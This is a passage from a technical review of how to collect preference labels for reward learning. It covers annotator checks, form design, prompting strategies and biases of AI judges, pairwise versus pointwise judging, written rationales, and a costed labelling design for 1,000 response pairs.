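| Instructed items, such as "Choose yellow below" | Not reading | One item each | Surveys |
| Known-answer items | Misunderstanding and low effort | One judgment each | Some labelling projects |
| Paradata, such as time on screen and clicks | Detecting low effort | Privacy concerns | Surveys |
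| Warnings to people who answer too fast | Speeding | Programming | Surveys |

In surveys, the warnings slowed people down without making them quit. Eckman and colleagues know of no research on whether plainer wording improves labels.

The question "Which response is better?" is plain but vague, so pilot interviews could improve it more than simpler wording would. If a developer asks ten people to think aloud as they answer, and half talk about accuracy while the others talk about tone, the question needs to define "better."

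Known-answer items can catch annotators who click at random. Suppose each annotator judges ten pairs with an obvious winner and has to get eight right. Someone flipping a coin passes 5% of the time, and someone who is right 90% of the time passes 93% of the time. But an annotator who always picks the longer response will also pass if the longer response is better in at least eight pairs. The worse response should be the longer or more confidently worded one in about half of the pairs.

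For PRIMEAPE, Mikhailov and colleagues gave each annotator five training examples, and a lead annotator checked their understanding before the real work began. The lead or a fellow annotator then reviewed the submissions. The project had no comparison group, so its results don't show how much the training, the review or the pay of $25 an hour improved the labels. In satisficing theory, training raises ability and pay raises motivation. Unlike an hourly wage, piecework rewards speeding.

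### One question per screen

Survey respondents consider each option more carefully when they answer a series of yes/no questions than when they tick all that apply. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested whether a similar change affects annotators. They randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a form for marking hate speech and offensive language. Every version covered the same 3,000 tweets, with three annotators per tweet.

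They then trained a small language model, BERT, on the labels from each version and tested it on labels from all five. The accuracy figures below give equal weight to flagged and unflagged tweets.

| Version of the form | Flagged as offensive (%) | Flagged as hateful (%) | Model accuracy, offensive (%) | Model accuracy, hateful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6 | 26.8 | 77.2 | 69.0 |
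| Hateful, then offensive, for each tweet | 58.8 | 29.6 | 79.2 | 70.4 |
| Offensive, then hateful, for each tweet | 58.5 | 28.2 | 80.2 | 68.1 |
| Hateful for all tweets, then offensive for all | 54.4 | 33.5 | 79.7 | 70.1 |
| Offensive for all tweets, then hateful for all | 59.0 | 31.8 | 79.4 | 69.6 |

The single screen produced the fewest hate speech and offensive language labels, and the model trained on its labels did worst at detecting offensive language. But for hate speech, the model trained on labels from one of the split versions did worse than the single-screen model. Kern and colleagues concluded that no version was clearly best. Eckman and colleagues' later summary sounds more favourable to split screens because it compares the single screen only with the split version that asked about hate speech first.

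It's also unclear why the single screen produced fewer labels. The hate speech button came first, so annotators may have selected it and moved on. That could explain why there were fewer offensive labels, but not why hate speech labels were at their lowest too. Another possibility is that seeing both categories together made annotators distinguish too sharply between them. More labels aren't necessarily better, since yes/no questions can encourage acquiescence.

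When annotators went through all the tweets twice, they flagged fewer tweets in whichever category came second. Fatigue is a plausible cause, though the researchers didn't test for it. Splitting the questions raised the maximum number of screens per annotator from 50 to 100.

Judging accuracy on one screen and relevance on the next would probably be harder for preference labels than for tweets. Rereading a tweet takes seconds, but a preference annotator has to reread two long responses or rely on memory.

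### Training people to fit the model

Reward learning assumes a rule for how people's sense of quality determines their choices. Developers usually look for a rule that matches how people already choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to get people to choose in the way the rule assumes.

Participants compared short paths that a vehicle took through a grid, after learning how many points each move, coin and destination was worth. People might prefer the path that has collected more points so far, or the one with better decisions. These two rules can favor different paths, for example when a vehicle picks up a coin but drives away from a valuable destination.

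The researchers tried three ways of steering choices:

- Showing participants each path's score under the chosen rule worked for both rules, with about 40 people per group. A developer couldn't do this in practice, because calculating the scores requires the values that the labels are supposed to reveal.
- Training participants to apply a rule also worked for both rules, with 10 people per group. When participants moved to a different game, the effect of the training lasted for the points rule but not for the decision rule.
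- Changing the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" had a small, statistically significant effect, with 9 people per group. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning the decision rule and then a new game tired people out. Participants who had to learn both reported more trouble focusing. The significance tests for training and wording treat each label as an independent observation, but each group's labels came from only nine or ten people, so the tests overstate how certain the results are.

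Labels that fit the rule better didn't always produce a better reward function. When people were trained on the points rule in the original game, the reward function learned from their choices led to worse behaviour than the one learned from the untrained group's choices.

The researchers could detect this because they had set the true values. Nobody knows the true value of a chatbot response, so training annotators to apply a rule could raise their agreement even if the rule is wrong. Most chatbot training also uses single responses, for which the two rules are largely the same. The most useful lesson for preference labelling is that a few words in the question can change the answers, and developers can test this cheaply in a pilot.

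### Prompting strategies for AI judges

Soumik compared nine strategies for reducing bias in five AI judges from 2025 or earlier. The simplest was a minimal prompt. Others had the judge analyze the answers step by step, had it score them on five criteria (a rubric), or ran it on both orders of the answers and recorded a tie if the verdicts conflicted. One strategy combined all three.

The table shows how three of the strategies changed agreement with human labels, in percentage points, compared with the minimal prompt. MT-Bench contains ordinary pairs of responses. In each LLMBar pair, one response is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal.

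| Judge | MT-Bench: both orders | Step by step | Combined | LLMBar: both orders | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.8 | +7.3 | +11.5 | −4.0 | +13.0 | +4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.7 | +2.0 | +7.5 | −1.5 | +3.0 | +1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.0 | +1.0 | +4.5 | −6.5 | +4.0 | −13.0 |
| GPT-4o | +1.5 | +0.4 | +0.7 | −11.1 | +3.0 | −8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.7 | +0.2 | −0.5 | −7.5 | 0.0 | −7.0 |

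The combined strategy gave the best result on MT-Bench, where Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.0% agreement at about $0.001 per pair, but the worst on LLMBar, where Llama fell from 66.5% to 53.5%.

Soumik advises against using both orders on data like LLMBar, but the loss of accuracy may come entirely from recording conflicting verdicts as ties. LLMBar's human labels contain no ties, so a tie always counts as wrong. Suppose GPT-4o always picks a winner and its choice changes with the order on 22% of pairs. It is right in exactly one of the two orders on each of those pairs, so a single call gets half of them right. Recording ties gets none of them right, which lowers accuracy by 11 points, almost exactly the loss Soumik found. A developer who sent the conflicting pairs to a person would keep the benefit of using both orders.

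Step-by-step analysis never lowered agreement on either benchmark and needs only one call, although the judge writes more text. It also reduced the preference for markdown, from 68 points to 49 for Claude and from 76 to 60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it didn't reduce the preference for longer answers in Soumik's padded pairs. Many of the gains are too small to be sure of, because a test on 400 pairs can't reliably detect a change of less than four or five points.

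### Typed decision models

In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues tested ordinary AI judges and typed decision models, which return probabilities instead of text, for nine biases. These concerned position, padding, emotional tone, fake citations, claimed majorities, famous model names, identity labels, irrelevant remarks and overlooked errors in reasoning.

For most of these, they added a cue that shouldn't matter and counted how many verdicts changed. They then subtracted the share that changed when they simply sent the same prompt again:

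$$\text{excess}=P(\text{verdict changes with the cue})-P(\text{verdict changes on repetition})$$

If adding a cue changes 15% of a judge's verdicts and repeating the task unchanged changes 9%, the cue's excess effect is 6 points. Without subtracting the changes due to repetition, an erratic judge would look biased. Lukassen and colleagues called a judge biased only if this excess was clearly above 5 points.

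All eight decision models were biased by position and emotional tone, and each was biased in three to eight of the twelve tests. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The ordinary judges from 2026 had much the same weakness. Some of this may be good judgment, since the answers in each pair differed mainly in clarity and an emotional rewrite can make an answer less clear.

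The 2026 judges were much less sensitive to order than the decision models, with an excess of at most 6 points compared with up to 24. But all five judges were biased against padding when it was in the better response, compared with only three decision models. Adapting a model to make decisions can also add a bias. A claimed majority changed 6% of Qwen3.8-27B's verdicts beyond chance, compared with 26% and 27% for two decision models built from it.

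Decision models are attractive because they are cheap. The median ordinary judge from 2026 cost 37 times as much as the median decision model and took six times as long, mostly because it wrote an explanation. The two kinds of judge were similarly accurate on the original prompts, and six of the eight decision models gave the same verdict on more than 99.7% of repeated prompts from the preference datasets.

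If a developer passes a decision model's uncertain verdicts to an ordinary judge, the second opinion is less independent than it seems, because the two kinds of judge tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts.

### Comparing responses or rating them one at a time

A pairwise judge compares two responses directly, while a pointwise judge rates each response alone and the higher rating wins. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether irrelevant features influence pairwise or pointwise judges more. They recorded which response a judge preferred in each of a set of MT-Bench response pairs. Then they had a language model rewrite the losing response to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, without changing its facts, and asked the judge again.

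The rewritten response became the winner in about 35% of pairwise comparisons but only 9% of pointwise ones. The four judges, all open models from the Llama and Qwen families, gave similar results. Making low-ranked chatbots' answers more assertive also moved those chatbots up considerably in a pairwise ranking, but changed a pointwise ranking less.

However, a judge can be hard to sway because it distinguishes too little between responses. Tripathi and colleagues also tested judges on pairs of responses that followed their formatting instructions equally well. The judges tied 85–93% of these pairs in the pointwise format and 2–7% in the pairwise format. Ties were correct here, but a useless judge that gave every response the same score would do even better on this test.

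This problem appears in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), which found no significant difference between pointwise scoring and direct comparison in agreement with human labels. Many of its judges gave every reply the same score. Among judges that did vary their scores, pointwise scoring was sometimes clearly better. For example, when Qwen 2.5 72B judged coherence, its agreement with people (kappa) was 0.35 with pointwise scoring and 0.25 with direct comparison.

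Pairwise judging has the opposite fault of picking a winner when the responses hardly differ. In Yagubyan's test, the two judges' average scores for the responses differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, yet both judges picked winners and often changed them when asked again.

Jeong and colleagues found that which format works better depends on the pairs of responses being judged. They also tested a hybrid in which the judge first comments on each response alone, then reads both comments and chooses the better response. The figures are percentages of verdicts that matched the human label.

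| Judge | LLMBar: pointwise | Pairwise | Hybrid | MT-Bench: pointwise | Pairwise | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 54.2 | 51.6 | 60.7 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 | 61.7 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 80.9 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 86.2 | 52.3 | 69.4 | 69.5 |

Pointwise judging did better on LLMBar's misleading pairs, but by only 2 points for GPT-4o, the strongest judge. Pointwise judging did much worse on MT-Bench, perhaps partly because of the scoring. The researchers used the plain ratings there, which often tie. On LLMBar, they averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, which rarely produces an exact tie.

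The hybrid takes three calls for a single pair instead of one. If each response appears in several pairs, the developer can reuse the comments, so each pair needs fewer extra calls. For example, comparing five responses in all ten pairings takes 15 calls instead of 10.

These four experiments tested only AI judges. For people, the evidence doesn't favour switching from comparisons to separate ratings. Comparison might amplify human biases too, since Jeong and colleagues cite psychological research in which people simplified complex choices by using limited information. But people find it hard to use a rating scale consistently, and the annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference often preferred one of two responses they had rated equally.

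### Separate criteria and written rationales

Asking about each criterion separately should stop a judge's general impression from deciding every answer. Requiring a rationale should make the judge reason before it chooses. Mikhailov and colleagues tested both ideas with the twelve PRIMEAPE judges. This table shows the average change in the judges' agreement with people, measured on a 100-point scale.

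| | No rationale | Rationale before each verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All five criteria in one call | Baseline | +1.4 |
| One call per criterion | −0.2 | −1.6 |

When judges wrote rationales, separate calls lowered agreement by 3.0 points, with a drop for every judge. They also required five calls per pair instead of one. The rationales were about twice as long in separate calls, but the extra length didn't lead to better verdicts.

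Even the 1.4-point gain comes mostly from three weak judges that returned usable verdicts more often when they had to write rationales. Six of the other nine judges got worse. Lukassen and colleagues likewise found that asking decision models about each criterion separately changed their average bias by at most about 4 points, and sometimes made it worse.

These results conflict with the earlier finding that checking several criteria in one call usually lowers accuracy. However, the judges in that study decided whether a response met a requirement, while those in PRIMEAPE decided which of two responses people preferred. A developer should test both set-ups on a small set of human labels before paying for extra calls.

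Reading an AI judge's rationales is a poor way to find its wrong verdicts. Mikhailov and colleagues showed people AI judges' rationales without the instruction or the responses, and asked which verdict each one supported. When the judge had disagreed with the human label, 87% of the rationales led readers to the judge's verdict and only 2% to the human label. Because the rationales fit the wrong verdicts so well, a developer looking for contradictions between the two would miss most of the errors.

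A rationale can still contain useful evidence when the verdict is wrong. Jeong and colleagues examined 100 wrong verdicts on misleading pairs, and in 64 of them the judge had correctly identified the flaws in the response it chose but had given them too little weight. For strict requirements, a developer could have the judge list violations and then apply a fixed rule, such as rejecting any response that exceeds a word limit.

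Rationales take people a lot of time to write. PRIMEAPE's annotators wrote about 150 words per comparison across the five criteria, which must account for much of the 12 minutes each one took. The project didn't include annotators who skipped the rationales, so it can't show whether writing them improved the labels. Wu's participants often justified a choice they hadn't made, which is a reason to doubt that it did.

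### A design for 1,000 pairs

Developers can save money by letting an AI judge label the easy pairs and sending the rest to people. Beck reports promising results from dividing satellite-image labeling this way, especially when the model's stated uncertainty determined which images went to people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes the more general problem of choosing the comparisons and annotators that teach the reward model most for a given budget. Close pairs may look informative by that standard, but people are also most likely to guess on them, so developers also need to budget for checking the labels.

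The following design for 1,000 pairs uses ten annotators and one AI judge. Both may call a tie.

1. The judge compares every pair in both orders, with step-by-step analysis. It also repeats 100 pairs in the same order.
2. The developer sends a pair to people if the judge's two verdicts conflict, if it calls a tie, or if its confidence is low. Suppose this applies to 250 pairs.
3. From the other 750, the developer draws 100 pairs for an audit. In 50 of them the judge chose the longer response, and in 50 the shorter.
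4. Two annotators judge each of these 350 pairs in opposite orders, and a third joins if they disagree. They don't see the judge's verdict, which could anchor them. The developer mixes uncertain and audited pairs in a different random order for each annotator.
5. Each annotator also judges ten known-answer pairs and, in a later session, sees ten earlier pairs again, five in the same order and five swapped. The judge takes the known-answer pairs too.

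Two annotators might disagree on 40% of the uncertain pairs and 20% of the audited ones, which would require 120 third verdicts.

| Part of the design | Judge's verdicts | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|
| First verdict on every pair | 1,000 | – |
| Same pairs, swapped | 1,000 | – |
| Repeats in the same order | 100 | – |
| 250 uncertain pairs, two people each | – | 500 |
| 100 audited pairs, two people each | – | 200 |
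| Third verdicts | – | 120 |
| Known-answer pairs | 20 | 100 |
| Repeated and swapped pairs | – | 100 |
| Total | 2,120 | 1,020 |

Without the checks, the judge would give one verdict on each of the 1,000 pairs, and each of the 250 uncertain pairs would get one human label. The checks add 1,120 verdicts and 770 human judgments. That brings the total to 1,020 human judgments, about as many as having one person label every pair and about a third as many as having three people label every pair.

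At PRIMEAPE's rate of about $5 per comparison, the human judgments would cost $5,100, though a form that doesn't ask for five rationales should cost less. The judge's verdicts would cost about $15 at the price Lukassen and colleagues paid for Claude Sonnet 5.5. A typed decision model would reduce that to a few cents. The saving is too small to matter here, but it would matter to a developer who needs millions of labels.

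The judge's repeats show how much of its inconsistency comes from the order of the responses. The human repeats give a less precise estimate. With only 50 in each order, people's consistency would have to differ by roughly 17 points between the two orders before a developer could rule out chance. There are also too few human repeats to judge any individual annotator.

The audit shows whether the judge's confident labels are safe to use. Suppose the judge chose the longer response in 450 of the 750 confident pairs, and people reject 10 of the 50 audited verdicts of that kind but only 3 of the 50 in favour of the shorter response. The estimated share of verdicts that people would reject is

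$$\frac{450\times 0.20+300\times 0.06}{750}=14.4\%$$

Most of those rejections would be in the 400 unaudited pairs where the judge chose the longer response. Having two people check each pair would require at least 800 more human judgments, so the developer might first change the judge's prompt and rerun the judge for about $15.

The developer can test whether annotators and the AI judge share a preference for longer responses by padding some responses in the known-answer pairs with text that adds nothing useful. If both prefer the padded versions, the developer should revise the instructions before buying more labels.
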